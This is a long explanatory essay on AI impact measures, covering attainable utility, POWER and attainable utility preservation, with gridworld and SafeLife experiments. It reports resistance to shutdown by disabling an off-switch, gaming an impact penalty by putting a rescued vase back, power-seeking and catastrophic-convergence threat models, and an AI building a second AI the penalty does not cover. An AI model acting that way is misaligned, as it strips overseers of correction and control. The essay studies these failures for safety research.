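In another discussion, Turner suggested that pursuing a goal without becoming more able to achieve it is a natural idea in ordinary life. For example, a manager can be told to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. Shah answered that this works because the instruction specifies particular things to avoid, but he was still unsure whether it would allow the manager to repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel that causes fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able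 to cure it. Almost any useful step towards a distant goal makes the goal easier to reach, so a ban on becoming more able could leave only actions that have immediate benefits.

If power means average ability across many goals, an agent with accurate beliefs can foresee everything and still lose power by doing something irreversible. A Driller might knowingly blast away a hiking trail to reach the ore. Its attainable utility for ore would be what it expected, but its attainable utility for hiking would fall. Shah said on a podcast that an agent's power never changes if its beliefs are extremely good, but he corrected himself after Victoria Krakovna, who also studies side effects in AI, pointed out the mistake.

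### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Krakovna argued that Shah's result came from his choice of baseline, since he compared each state with the one before it. If an action is instead compared with doing nothing, it can have an impact even for a perfect forecaster. The deer's climb to the ridge still has an impact of 9, because that figure doesn't depend on the deer being surprised.

This comparison also helps to assign responsibility. In Krakovna's example, one passenger steps on her foot during a bus ride and another steals her wallet. Comparing her situation before and after the ride gives the total impact on her. To find the first passenger's share, she compares what happened with a ride on which that passenger did nothing and the thief still took her wallet.

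Shah replied that if doing nothing means other drivers fall unconscious at the wheel, then they have an enormous impact on us at every moment by continuing to drive. Krakovna suggested a baseline in which they never left their garages. Shah said the roads in that baseline would always be empty, so we should constantly feel the loss of being unable to drive at 120 miles per hour.

Part of the dispute is about when the inaction begins. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes a baseline that branches off when the agent is first deployed from one that branches off just before its latest action. Shah pointed out that a human life has no obvious equivalent to the definite start of a training run. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) notes that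 an AI driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it stopped acting.

Shah preferred to compare events with what the person had expected others to do. Normal driving then has almost no impact, while a driver who actually fell unconscious would have a large one. Krakovna objected that this comparison is also hypothetical, and that people may not have a single, definite expectation. Shah's comparison also brings back the original problem, since a person who predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would again experience no impact.

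Small actions can have large and unpredictable effects in a chaotic environment, so the future after almost any action differs greatly from the future after inaction. Lindner and colleagues argue that if impact is measured by comparing the two, an AI that can predict those differences in detail would find nearly every action heavily penalised and might do nothing. They don't recommend making it worse at forecasting, because it needs to foresee harmful side effects to avoid them. A measure based on attainable utility should help because it ignores differences that leave every relevant goal equally achievable, though it would still need to distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane.

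Shah eventually gave less weight to his original objection because Krakovna had convinced him that the sequence takes the viewpoint of an agent that things happen to, while the main practical concern is what an AI does to other agents. An AI that floods a forest as planned isn't surprised, but the deer's attainable utility still falls from 10 to 0.

### Measuring against less informed beliefs

We can also keep impact above zero by calculating it from beliefs less accurate than the agent's own. Suppose the Driller is certain that the landslide is coming, but we use the estimates of a forecaster who gives it a 10% chance. The landslide then has an impact of +81 instead of 0.

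Shah mentioned this approach in the newsletter and said its main drawback is that it doesn't use the AI's own understanding of the world. A forecaster who doesn't know that a drill can cut the rock would see no value in the vein. If the Driller cleared away rubble to reach it, the forecaster would record no gain in ability. A more capable agent is likely to have more options that the forecaster doesn't understand, and those are the most important ones for a penalty on power to detect.

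The resulting figures also mix the effects of an event with the forecaster's mistakes. If the forecaster believes that the lottery ticket has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, it values the ticket at 0.1. The true chance is 1 in 100, so the average impact of the draw is +0.9, even though the odds haven't changed. Turner's definition doesn't specify how ignorant the forecaster should be, so someone would have to decide.

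### Several agents in one world

Shah replied to Turner that if he wanted a neat formalisation, he might look at power in a setting with several agents. An agent there can't be "larger" than its environment, so it can't have perfectly calibrated beliefs about what will happen.

Suppose that each morning the Walker and the Driller choose a side of the river at the same moment. The Walker wants them to be on opposite sides, and the Driller wants them to be on the same side. They can't both predict each other perfectly, because then both would get what they wanted, and their goals conflict. At least one of them will sometimes be surprised, and so impacted.

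This doesn't remove the difficulty with averages. If both miners choose by tossing a coin, each can correctly believe it has an even chance of success. If success is worth 10 tonnes and failure nothing, the impacts are +5 and −5, which still average to zero. The expected impact differs from zero only if an agent's beliefs are miscalibrated, and it then partly measures the agent's error, as it did with the ill-informed forecaster.

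Shah suggested exploring this direction but did not work it out. The approach also depends on the other agents being hard to predict. An AI far more capable than everyone around it might predict their behaviour so well that it was almost back in the single-agent case, where its own rise to power would not count as an impact on it.

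## Comparing the impact of an event across agents

The landslide in the valley had an impact of +90 on the Driller and 0 on the Walker, so it affected the Driller more. This comparison is meaningful because both miners want ore at the road and both figures are in tonnes. When two agents share a goal and a unit of reward, and discount the future at the same rate, we can subtract one impact from the other or say that one is three times as large.

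The deer and the fish are harder to compare. The flood had an impact of −10 on the deer and +10 on the fish, but this doesn't show that the fish gained as much as the deer lost. The figures match in size only because the example gave each animal a reward of 1 for every day of its own life. If the fish had received 24 a day, one for each hour, the impact on it would have been +240, and it would have behaved in the same way.

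### What survives a change of scale

Suppose we multiply an agent's utility for every outcome by a positive number $a$ and then add a number $b$. The expected utility of every plan changes by the same rule, so the best plan is still the best, and the agent makes the same choices as before. The impact of an event becomes:

$$\left[aV(s')+b\right]-\left[aV(s)+b\right]=a\left[V(s')-V(s)\right]$$

The $b$ cancels, leaving the impact multiplied by $a$. The sign of an impact therefore stays the same, and so does the ratio between two impacts on the same agent. We can say that a flood harmed the deer twice as much as a drought did. But to say that the flood harmed the deer twice as much as it helped the fish, we first have to decide how large the deer's unit of utility is compared with the fish's.

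This decision can determine which agent counts as more affected. Suppose two agents gather fruit, and each one's attainable utility is the number of crates it can gather. A flood lowers the weak agent's attainable utility from 10 to 5 and the strong agent's from 1,000 to 900. The strong agent loses more fruit (100 crates against 5), but the weak agent loses a larger share of what it could have gathered (50% against 10%). A merchant who buys from both would care about the number of crates lost, while someone worried about which agent will go hungry would look at the shares.

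Now suppose that only the weak agent wants fruit and the strong agent wants to map caves. The strong agent still loses 100, or 10%. We can rewrite the weak agent's utility in ways that make no difference to anything it does:

| Weak agent's utility | Before | After | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Multiplied by 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| With 90 added | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5% |

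The weak agent loses more than the strong one in the second row and less in the third, whether losses are compared in absolute terms or as shares. Multiplying by more than 20 reverses the comparison of absolute losses, and adding more than 40 reverses the comparison of shares.

### The economists' debate

Jevons (1871), in *The Theory of Political Economy*, argued that value depends entirely on utility, and that economics has to be mathematical because it deals with quantities. Even so, he saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in two minds. In a passage that Levy and Peart (2016) quote, he supposes that one mind is a thousand times more susceptible than another, and says that nobody could ever discover the difference if the ratio were the same "in all directions". Scaling susceptibility in this way is the same operation as multiplying the weak agent's utility by 100. Jevons added that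 he would not need to make such comparisons even if he could.

Irving Fisher was more willing to make such comparisons. In *Economic Essays in Honor of John Bates Clark* (1927), he accepted that philosophers could doubt whether anyone can compare two people's minds, but noted that they could equally doubt comparisons between one mind's states at different times. He thought people constantly make both kinds of comparison in practice. For example, a housewife knows her family's wants almost as well as her own, and she can assume that another woman has comparable wants unless that woman is unusual.

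Fisher's argument depends on the two people being alike, so it gives some support to comparing neighbours, but much less to comparing a person with a deer or with a machine built to make paperclips.

Many economists then tried to do without these comparisons. According to *Values in Economic Science*, eliminating them was a central innovation of the New Welfare Economics, which began in 1939. Lionel Robbins was the best-known critic of such comparisons, but in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he set out to show that his disagreement with Harrod made very little practical difference.

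Engineers may be able to read an AI's reward directly from its program, but they still couldn't compare it with another agent's utility, because whoever wrote the program chose the reward's unit arbitrarily. Jevons attributed the difficulty of comparing utilities to minds being closed to one another, which would not explain this case. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* reaches a similar conclusion about people. Even a device that measured each person's utility would not solve the problem as a thermometer does for temperature, because the problem comes from there being different subjects, not from their minds being closed.

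We could instead choose the scale by deciding whose gains and losses matter most. In *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) describes scaling people's utilities so that equal increases have equal social importance. He thinks this procedure is uncontroversial mainly because it has so little content. If we decide that the weak agent's loss matters more, we can choose units that make it the larger number, but the number then only reflects our decision. Sen contrasts such numbers with utilities that have independent descriptive content, which can conflict with our view of what matters.

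### Choosing a common scale

Dividing each loss by the agent's baseline gives the 50% and 10% in the flood example. The result no longer depends on the unit, but it still depends on where zero is, and the comparison assumes that zero means the same thing for both agents. For fruit, zero means no crates, but many goals have no such natural zero.

The method also fails for some baselines. The stranded fish started at 0, so its gain can't be expressed as a percentage. If an agent's goal is to limit damage and its utility falls from −10 to −15, dividing the change of −5 by the baseline of −10 gives +50%, which makes a loss look like a gain. AUP also divides by a scaling term, but it does so to set the strength of a penalty on one agent.

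A second method sets the worst outcome for each agent to 0 and the best to 1. This removes the effect of multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive constant or adding a constant to them, but it assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally for every agent. Suppose the weak agent's utility can range from 0 to 20 and the strong agent's from 0 to 2,000. The flood then lowers the weak agent's attainable utility by 0.25 and the strong agent's by 0.05. If the strong agent's utility could only range from 800 to 1,000, the same flood would lower its attainable utility by 0.5, twice as much as the weak agent's. Discovering an outcome worse than the previous worst could therefore shrink every measured impact on an agent, even though the events were the same.

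The comparison also depends on whether the range covers everything the goal allows or only what the agent can reach. Suppose a drought closes the valley and reduces the Walker's attainable output from 10 tonnes to 0 and the Driller's from 100 to 0. If we scale each miner by its own best result, both lose 1, which hides the difference in capability. If we use 100 tonnes as the maximum for both, the Walker loses 0.1 and the Driller loses 1. To study the effect of capability, the range should cover everything the goal allows.

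The third method is to calculate how an event changes an agent's attainable utility for many goals and average the results. This requires a set of goals, a weight for each one and a common scale for the results. If the rewards for one goal run up to 1,000 and the rest only up to 1, that goal will dominate the average. Keeping all the rewards within the same bounds helps, but it again requires the assumptions behind the 0-to-1 scale.

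### Value impact and objective impact

Turner considers many goals in order to separate two ways in which an event can matter. **Value impact** matters only to agents with similar goals, while **objective impact** matters to agents with almost any goal. He imagines robots on a distant planet that care only about collections of pebbles. Turning all the pebbles into obsidian blocks would be a catastrophe for these robots, but most people would not care. An asteroid hitting the Earth would matter to both a person and a pebble-collecting robot living there, because neither can pursue its goal after being destroyed.

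One event can have both kinds of impact. In another of Turner's examples, someone gets a promotion. The person cares about the new position, which is a value impact, and the extra cash is useful for many goals, which is an objective impact.

Turner calls an impact "objective" if it doesn't depend on the agent's values, even if agents elsewhere are unaffected. Finding $100 matters to agents at that place and time, whatever they want, but it doesn't affect the rest of the universe. Similarly, the asteroid wouldn't affect a pebble-collecting robot on another planet. Turner also sets aside agents that consider every outcome equally good, since nothing could have an impact on them.

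The examples with money also work only if the agent can spend it. A deer that finds $100 in the forest can't, so the money has no impact on the deer for almost any goal it might have. Objective impact therefore depends on the agent's abilities, even though it doesn't depend on the agent's particular goals.

### Average ability across goals

POWER gives this idea a formula. For a state $s$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* defines it as:

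$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

For each reward function $R$, we take the agent's attainable utility and subtract the reward for its present state, which it can no longer influence. We then average over the distribution. As in the calculation for the patient Driller, the fraction in front turns the discounted total into a steady amount per step.

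Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. A second agent, which can also move to another state and stay there, has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. A third agent, which can visit the other state but has to return after one step, has a POWER of about 0.59 when $\gamma=0.9$. An event that closed off the other state would reduce the second agent's POWER by 1/6.

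Events that an agent can easily reverse have little effect on its POWER if it is patient. Turner proves that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the difference is at most 0.01. Whether an agent can return to the earlier state depends on its capabilities. Without the bridge, the Driller can still cross the river and return, but the Walker can't.

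The thesis's example of nearly undiscoverable actions shows how much capability can matter even after averaging over goals. An agent at a junction can go left or right, to states that have five endings between them, two of which are almost impossible to find by chance. Three agents at this junction, with the same distribution of goals, have different POWER. An agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. One that knows how to reach every ending except the two hidden ones has 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards. One that knows how to reach all five has 5/6.

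Two invented rockfalls affect these agents differently. The first seals off the left-hand side, which contains two easy endings. The second seals off the two hidden endings on the right.

| Agent | POWER before | After losing the left side | After losing the hidden endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Can find three endings | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Can find all five | 5/6 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

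Losing the left side lowers the second agent's attainable utility by 1/4 and the third's by only 1/12, because the third can use the hidden endings instead. Losing the hidden endings affects only the agent that could find them.

POWER also depends on which distribution of goals someone chooses. If the distribution contains only the goal of being in a particular dead end, that dead end has the highest possible POWER. Turner deals with this by starting with any bounded distribution and considering every way of swapping the rewards between states. If one state offers a copy of another's options, perhaps along with others, it has more POWER than the other state under at least as many of the resulting distributions as it has less.

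The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to using results of this kind to predict what AI systems will do, because human designers use judgement when they choose a system's goals. Measuring impact as an average over every possible goal raises a similar worry. The average may mostly reflect goals that nobody has, and a flood that frustrates those goals could have little effect on anything that deer, fish or people want.

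### Whether power gives a complete ranking

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how far we can rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He describes each situation by the lotteries the agent could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to every possible outcome. In the simplest case, one situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more.

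A stricter relation requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes is then better off with the larger set, because it can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Two further relations allow outcomes to be swapped, so control over one pair of outcomes can count the same as control over a different pair.

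The stricter relation identifies some objective impacts without averaging. If an event shrinks an agent's options in every direction, the agent is worse off no matter what its goal is. Death is usually an example because it leaves only one lottery, which Tarsney supposes a living agent could have obtained by doing nothing. He acknowledges that clear cases are rare, because most choices open some possibilities and close others.

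Tarsney then considers an agent with an unknown goal. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to receive any given utility, that no utility function can be ruled out in advance, and that the agent has some preference between outcomes. He proves that no complete ranking of situations can guarantee that such an agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. The proof compares two kinds of influence. With ten outcomes, it works like this:

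- In the first situation, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine each have a probability of 1/9.
- In the second situation, the agent can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, and the other nine each have a probability of 1/12.

An "easy to please" agent gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and one a utility of 0. It gets 1 in the first situation, by ruling out the bad outcome, and 11/12 in the second. A "hard to please" agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, so it gets 1/9 in the first situation and 1/4 in the second. An event that moves both agents from the first situation to the second has an impact of about −0.08 on the easy-to-please agent and +0.14 on the hard-to-please one. Rescaling the agents' utilities by positive factors can't make these impacts agree, because it never changes their signs.

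POWER can still rank the two situations because it uses a particular distribution of goals. If we average over these two types of agent, the first situation ranks higher when more than 62.5% of them are easy to please, and the second ranks higher when fewer are. Tarsney's result is consistent with Turner's formula, but it shows that some of the formula's rankings depend on the distribution.

The problem is less serious near the extremes. An agent with absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, can do at least as well as it could in any other situation, whatever its goal. But the size of a loss still depends on the goal. Suppose an event takes away all of an agent's control and leaves ten equally likely outcomes. The easy-to-please agent's attainable utility falls from 1 to 0.9, while the hard-to-please agent's falls from 1 to 0.1.

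### The same resource in different hands

Sen had described a similar structure in 1979, with resources in place of events. He criticised John Rawls's proposal to judge people's advantage by their "primary goods", such as rights, income and wealth, which every rational person is presumed to want. Sen objected that people's needs vary with their health, location, climate and body size, so equal shares of these goods can leave some people worse off than others. He wanted to treat advantage as "a relationship between persons and goods".

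Primary goods, like the cash in Turner's promotion example, are useful for many goals. Sen's objection applies to both. We can know that almost anyone would want a resource without knowing how much a particular person can do with it.

Sen introduced his concept of capability in this lecture, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*. Later writers use "conversion factors" for the conditions that determine whether someone can turn resources into something they can do or be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* lists personal, sociopolitical and environmental ones. Sen's sense of "capability" is broader than the one in the valley example, where the word means only the set of policies open to a miner. The landslide leaves the Driller's policies unchanged but gives it a new capability in Sen's sense, because it can now obtain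 ore from the vein.

Sen also shows why the person who gains most from a resource may not have the strongest claim to it. In one of his examples, a disabled person gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income. To illustrate with numbers, suppose the other person's utility is the square root of their income and there are 100 units of income to divide. An equal split gives the disabled person a utility of about 3.5 and the other person about 7.1. Maximising total utility gives the disabled person only 20 units and the other person 80, with utilities of about 2.2 and 8.9. Each of the 30 units moved from the equal split has a larger impact on the person who gains it than on the person who loses it, but the disabled person, who was already worse off, falls further behind.

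Utility also does not always reflect a disadvantage. Sen imagines that the disabled person is as happy as everyone else because of a cheerful disposition or low aspirations. This person has no disadvantage in terms of utility, despite still being disabled. Tarsney's easy-to-please agent raises a similar problem, because its attainable utility falls by only 0.1 when it loses all control over which of the ten outcomes occurs.

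## Using an AI's own abilities to limit its impact

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in an AI's own abilities. This protects people only if those changes tend to accompany changes in what people can achieve. Turner had reasons to expect this, but they apply to some harms much better than others.

### The task reward and the penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, begin with a task reward $R$ that the designers may have got wrong. The designers also supply a set of auxiliary goals, and the robot learns how well it could do at each one. To score an action $a$ in state $s$, the robot then does the following:

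1. For each auxiliary goal $i$, it compares $Q_i(s,a)$, its attainable utility after the action, with $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, its attainable utility after doing nothing.
2. It takes the size of each difference, ignoring the sign, and adds them up.
3. It divides the sum by the total it could attain after doing nothing, because the units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary.
4. It multiplies the result by a number $\lambda$ and subtracts this from the task reward.

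$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 for delivering a crate, and its auxiliary goals are stacking pallets and sweeping the floor. If it does nothing, it can attain 10 for pallets and 40 for sweeping. A shortcut through a shelf delivers the crate at once but lowers these to 4 and 36. The changes add up to 10, a fifth of the original total of 50. With $\lambda=0.67$, the default in the paper's experiments, the robot's reward for the shortcut is $1-0.67\times0.2=0.866$.

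Going around the shelf takes two steps longer and changes neither ability. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, the delay multiplies the value of the delivery by $0.996^2\approx0.992$. This loss is smaller than the penalty for breaking the shelf, so the robot goes around. Without the penalty, it would break the shelf to save two steps.

Turner and colleagues loosely describe $\lambda$ as the designers' belief about how wrong the task reward might be. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the robot never finished a task by reaching its goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to 0. This made the penalty as large as the scaling term and left the robot with a negative reward of $1-\lambda$.

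Designers can start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the robot does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful values may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the robot from doing nothing to causing harm.

### Comparing each action with waiting

The robot makes this comparison afresh at every step. If it instead compared the present with a world in which it had never acted, it could have a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so the penalty would continue for as long as the vase stayed whole. The robot could do better by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Under the step-by-step comparison, the robot is penalized only once for the rescue, and putting the vase back could only add to the penalty.

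However, undoing an effect is sometimes useful. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example from Krakovna in which a robot opens the door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the robot looks ahead, it incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door, so it has no incentive to close it.

Delayed effects cause a different problem. Suppose the robot will be off after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 and being off is worth 0, so disabling the switch should incur a penalty of 250 before scaling. The actual penalty is 1, because the value of waiting is calculated as if the robot waits one step and then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it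 can, which means disabling the switch on the next step.

Turner and colleagues fix this by comparing two longer futures, one in which the robot acts and then does nothing for several steps, and one in which it does nothing throughout. The robot is still on at the end of the first future and off at the end of the second, so the penalty is large. But Lindner and colleagues point out that this method misjudges actions that need a follow-up. If a robot jumps, for example, it is treated as doing nothing after it leaves the ground, so the comparison leaves out any preparation for landing.

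### Why gains count as well as losses

Krakovna's relative reachability, an earlier method, penalises a robot only for reducing the range of states it can reach. AUP also penalises increases in ability, which seems odd at first because nobody minds a robot getting better at what its designers really want.

But the designers also need to stay able to correct the robot. Disabling the off-switch raises the robot's attainable utility from 0 to 250, so a penalty on losses alone would never apply. Penalising both gains and losses discourages the robot from resisting a shutdown that would otherwise happen, and from shutting itself down when it would otherwise have stayed on.

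The drawback is that an impact penalty can also apply to welcome gains. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. People would want the AI to use it, but the penalty would discourage it from doing so.

### From the AI's abilities to ours

The argument in the 2019 paper is about a single agent. Breaking factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, because damaged equipment can't make any kind of widget. A robot that preserves its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to achieve the goal it should have had, even if nobody has written that goal down.

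Turner relies mainly on his catastrophic convergence conjecture to extend this from the robot's abilities to ours. According to this conjecture, if an AI's goals don't match ours, the best way to achieve its goals tends to be catastrophic for us, because they give it an incentive to seek power.

Turner's "AU landscape" is the set of attainable utilities for all the goals an agent might have in an environment. Because agents share their surroundings, one agent's actions can change this landscape for everyone. In his example, someone takes a settlement from a settler, fortifies it and hires guards. The new owner can farm the land or give it back, but the settler can do very little with it. The new owner is still *able* to give the settler what he wants, but may never choose to.

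Turner then defines a catastrophe for an agent as an event that destroys its ability to get what it wants. If an event does this to many agents with different goals, as an asteroid strike would, he calls it an objective catastrophe.

The next premise is that people can achieve a good deal in the long run if they keep control over the future. Human values are complicated, but Turner thinks that people with enough energy, time and skill can usually build something they value. If so, most catastrophes for people would be losses of power, which would also hurt agents with other goals.

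Turner's last premise is that, realistically, an AI has an incentive to take control away from people only if it needs that control for its own goal. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and agents that need the same resources get in each other's way. He makes an exception for an "evil" AI that values harming people for its own sake.

An AI with no incentive to gain power therefore has little incentive to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goal. Designers could then penalise changes in the AI's power without first explaining human values to it.

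Turner claims only a tendency, and he accepts that an AI could trigger a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid, without seeking power. He also considers only one highly capable AI, not the wider effects of many people deploying similar systems. The premise about resources relies partly on his theorems about goals drawn from a distribution, so Thorstad's objection that designers don't choose goals that way applies here too.

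One reader suggested a weaker conjecture, that if the best policy for a non-evil goal is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. This leaves open how many goals have catastrophic best policies, but it would be enough for AUP, which only has to remove the incentive to seek power where one exists. However, the conjecture only covers catastrophes that an AI has a reason to cause. An AI can also do serious harm to things that don't affect its own power.

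### A well and a cupboard

Suppose a robot works near a village. Its auxiliary goals are stacking stone and cutting timber, neither of which needs water. If it does nothing, its attainable utilities for these goals add up to 50. The villagers' attainable utility for their own goals is also 50. The table shows three things the robot might do.

| Action | Robot | Penalty before scaling | Villagers |
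|---|---|---|---|
| Drains the village well | 50 → 50 | 0 | 50 → 5 |
| Loses the key to its own tool cupboard | 50 → 30 | 20 | 50 → 50 |
| Seizes the village's fuel and machinery | 50 → 90 | 40 | 50 → 5 |

Draining the well ruins the villagers but incurs no penalty. Losing the key to a locked cupboard that only the robot uses harms nobody else, yet with $\lambda=0.67$ it incurs a penalty of $0.67\times20/50=0.268$. If the robot had to do one or the other to finish its task, it would drain the well.

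One remedy is to choose auxiliary goals that relate to what people need. Turner suggests first training an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then using what it learned about those goals to calculate penalties for an agent with a more ambitious task. The second agent would incur penalties for breaking vases, making a mess and interfering with equipment.

In the village, we could add the goal of keeping water in the well, with a reward of 1 a day and a discount factor of 0.9. The robot's attainable utility for this goal is 10 if it leaves the well alone and 0 if it drains a well it can't refill. Draining the well now incurs a penalty, but only because somebody thought of the well beforehand. Lindner and colleagues consider it an open problem to specify goals that capture what people care about in every situation, since designers could get these goals wrong just as they could the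 original reward.

This remedy works less well when the robot is more capable. If the robot had a deep pump that could refill the well by the next day, draining it would lower the robot's attainable utility only from 10 to $0+0.9\times10=9$. The villagers have no pump, so they get their water back only if the robot refills the well. Their position resembles that of the settler outside the fortified settlement.

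Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency* that protecting an agent's ability to reach different states may not limit its impact. A sufficiently powerful agent has so many actions available that it can affect the world greatly and still be able to achieve its goals. They call both this kind of measure and AUP's "indexical" because each refers to the agent itself. Citing work by Stuart Armstrong, they add that an AI penalized for increasing its own abilities could create a second AI whose actions the penalty doesn't cover.

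If designers can't foresee which harms matter, they can generate auxiliary goals by giving each state a random reward between 0 and 1. Some of these goals will give higher rewards to states in which the well is full. Suppose a patient robot can stand in any of ten places, with the well either full or empty, which makes 20 states. The highest of the 20 random rewards is on average $20/21\approx0.952$. After the robot drains a well it can't refill, it can reach only ten states, and the average highest reward among them is $10/11\approx0.909$.

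The robot therefore loses a little under 5% of its attainable utility, while the villagers lose 90%. A robot that could stand in a hundred places would lose only about 0.5%, because it would have many other good states to choose from. A penalty based on random goals can reflect an irreversible change, but its size depends on the robot's alternatives, not the villagers'.

Another reply is Turner's conjecture that the worst harms come from seeking power. This covers seizing the fuel and machinery, which raises the robot's attainable utility to 90 and incurs the largest penalty in the table. It doesn't cover draining the well, because the robot gains no power by doing so. The robot might drain the well just because it was in the way.

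### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues first tested AUP in gridworlds, which are very small simulated worlds made of squares. At each step, the agent could move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. There were five levels:

- **Options:** reach a goal square without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner.
- **Damage:** reach the goal without bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
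- **Correction:** don't disable an off-switch, even though the agent can't otherwise reach the goal before it shuts down.
- **Offset:** rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back.
- **Interference:** reach the goal without stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the task. The researchers also deducted 2 from its score for the side effect, but the agent never observed this deduction. The default number of random auxiliary goals was 30. The simplest version of AUP, which looked only one step ahead, learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes. The other versions had a perfect model of the level and planned nine steps ahead.

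The comparison included a standard learning agent with no penalty, relative reachability, and variants of AUP that each changed one design choice. Turner later listed the levels in which each agent fell short of the best outcome:

| Agent | Levels failed |
|---|---|
| Standard agent, no penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |
| Full AUP | None |
| AUP looking one step ahead | Correction |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Correction, Interference |
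| AUP compared with never having acted | Offset |
| AUP penalising losses only | Correction |

The design choices were meant to prevent several of these failures. The agent whose impact was measured against never having acted put the vase back on the belt, and the agent penalised only for losses disabled its off-switch. Turner and colleagues also report that AUP compared favourably with relative reachability.

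Five random auxiliary goals were enough to avoid the side effects. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. Otherwise, they would have expected to need an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "don't have side effects". But the levels were tiny, and the Correction level had only about 19 states, so a few random goals could cover much of what might happen there.

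### The SafeLife tests

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. There, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so one disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. It earned none for leaving the green patterns alone, but the researchers measured how much the green cells ended up differing from how they would have been without the agent.

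These worlds can have billions of states, which makes a random goal over all of them too hard to learn. Instead, the agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain, and in most tasks it then trained on the real task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps.

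The main comparison was with PPO, a standard learning method, trained without a penalty. The results were averages over several random training runs on each set of levels.

| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar to PPO's |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO's |
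| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

An agent with a simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting condition, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks but earned less reward in all four. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. DQN, another standard method without a penalty, also did very badly in that task.

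The benefit varied between runs. In another experiment on the first task, with different sets of levels, AUP earned 98% as much reward as PPO and caused just over half as many side effects. The results with four or eight auxiliary goals surprised the researchers, because more goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. At the highest settings of $\lambda$, the agent stopped moving.

The main results come from levels the agents had trained on. When every episode used a new level, AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely memorised safe routes.

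Both sets of experiments are evidence that one agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. They don't show whether a powerful AI's abilities are correlated with those of weaker people, because nothing in these worlds represents the villagers. The person in the Damage level, who disappears if the agent bumps into them, has no goals, and neither do the green cells. The scores measure whether the agent left these things undisturbed, not what a second, weaker agent could still achieve afterwards.

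A test of the well problem would need an agent that has needs the AI doesn't share and lacks the AI's means of repairing the damage. Turner expected AUP to have more trouble with effects far from the AI, because they may not change the AI's auxiliary values the way effects on nearby objects do.

### What a trained system pursues

Turner has since attached a warning to his essays on AUP because they treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. He now considers this a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of AI. He thinks a reward usually works more like a learning rate, which controls how strongly each piece of experience changes a system during training, so the trained system need not pursue reward at all.

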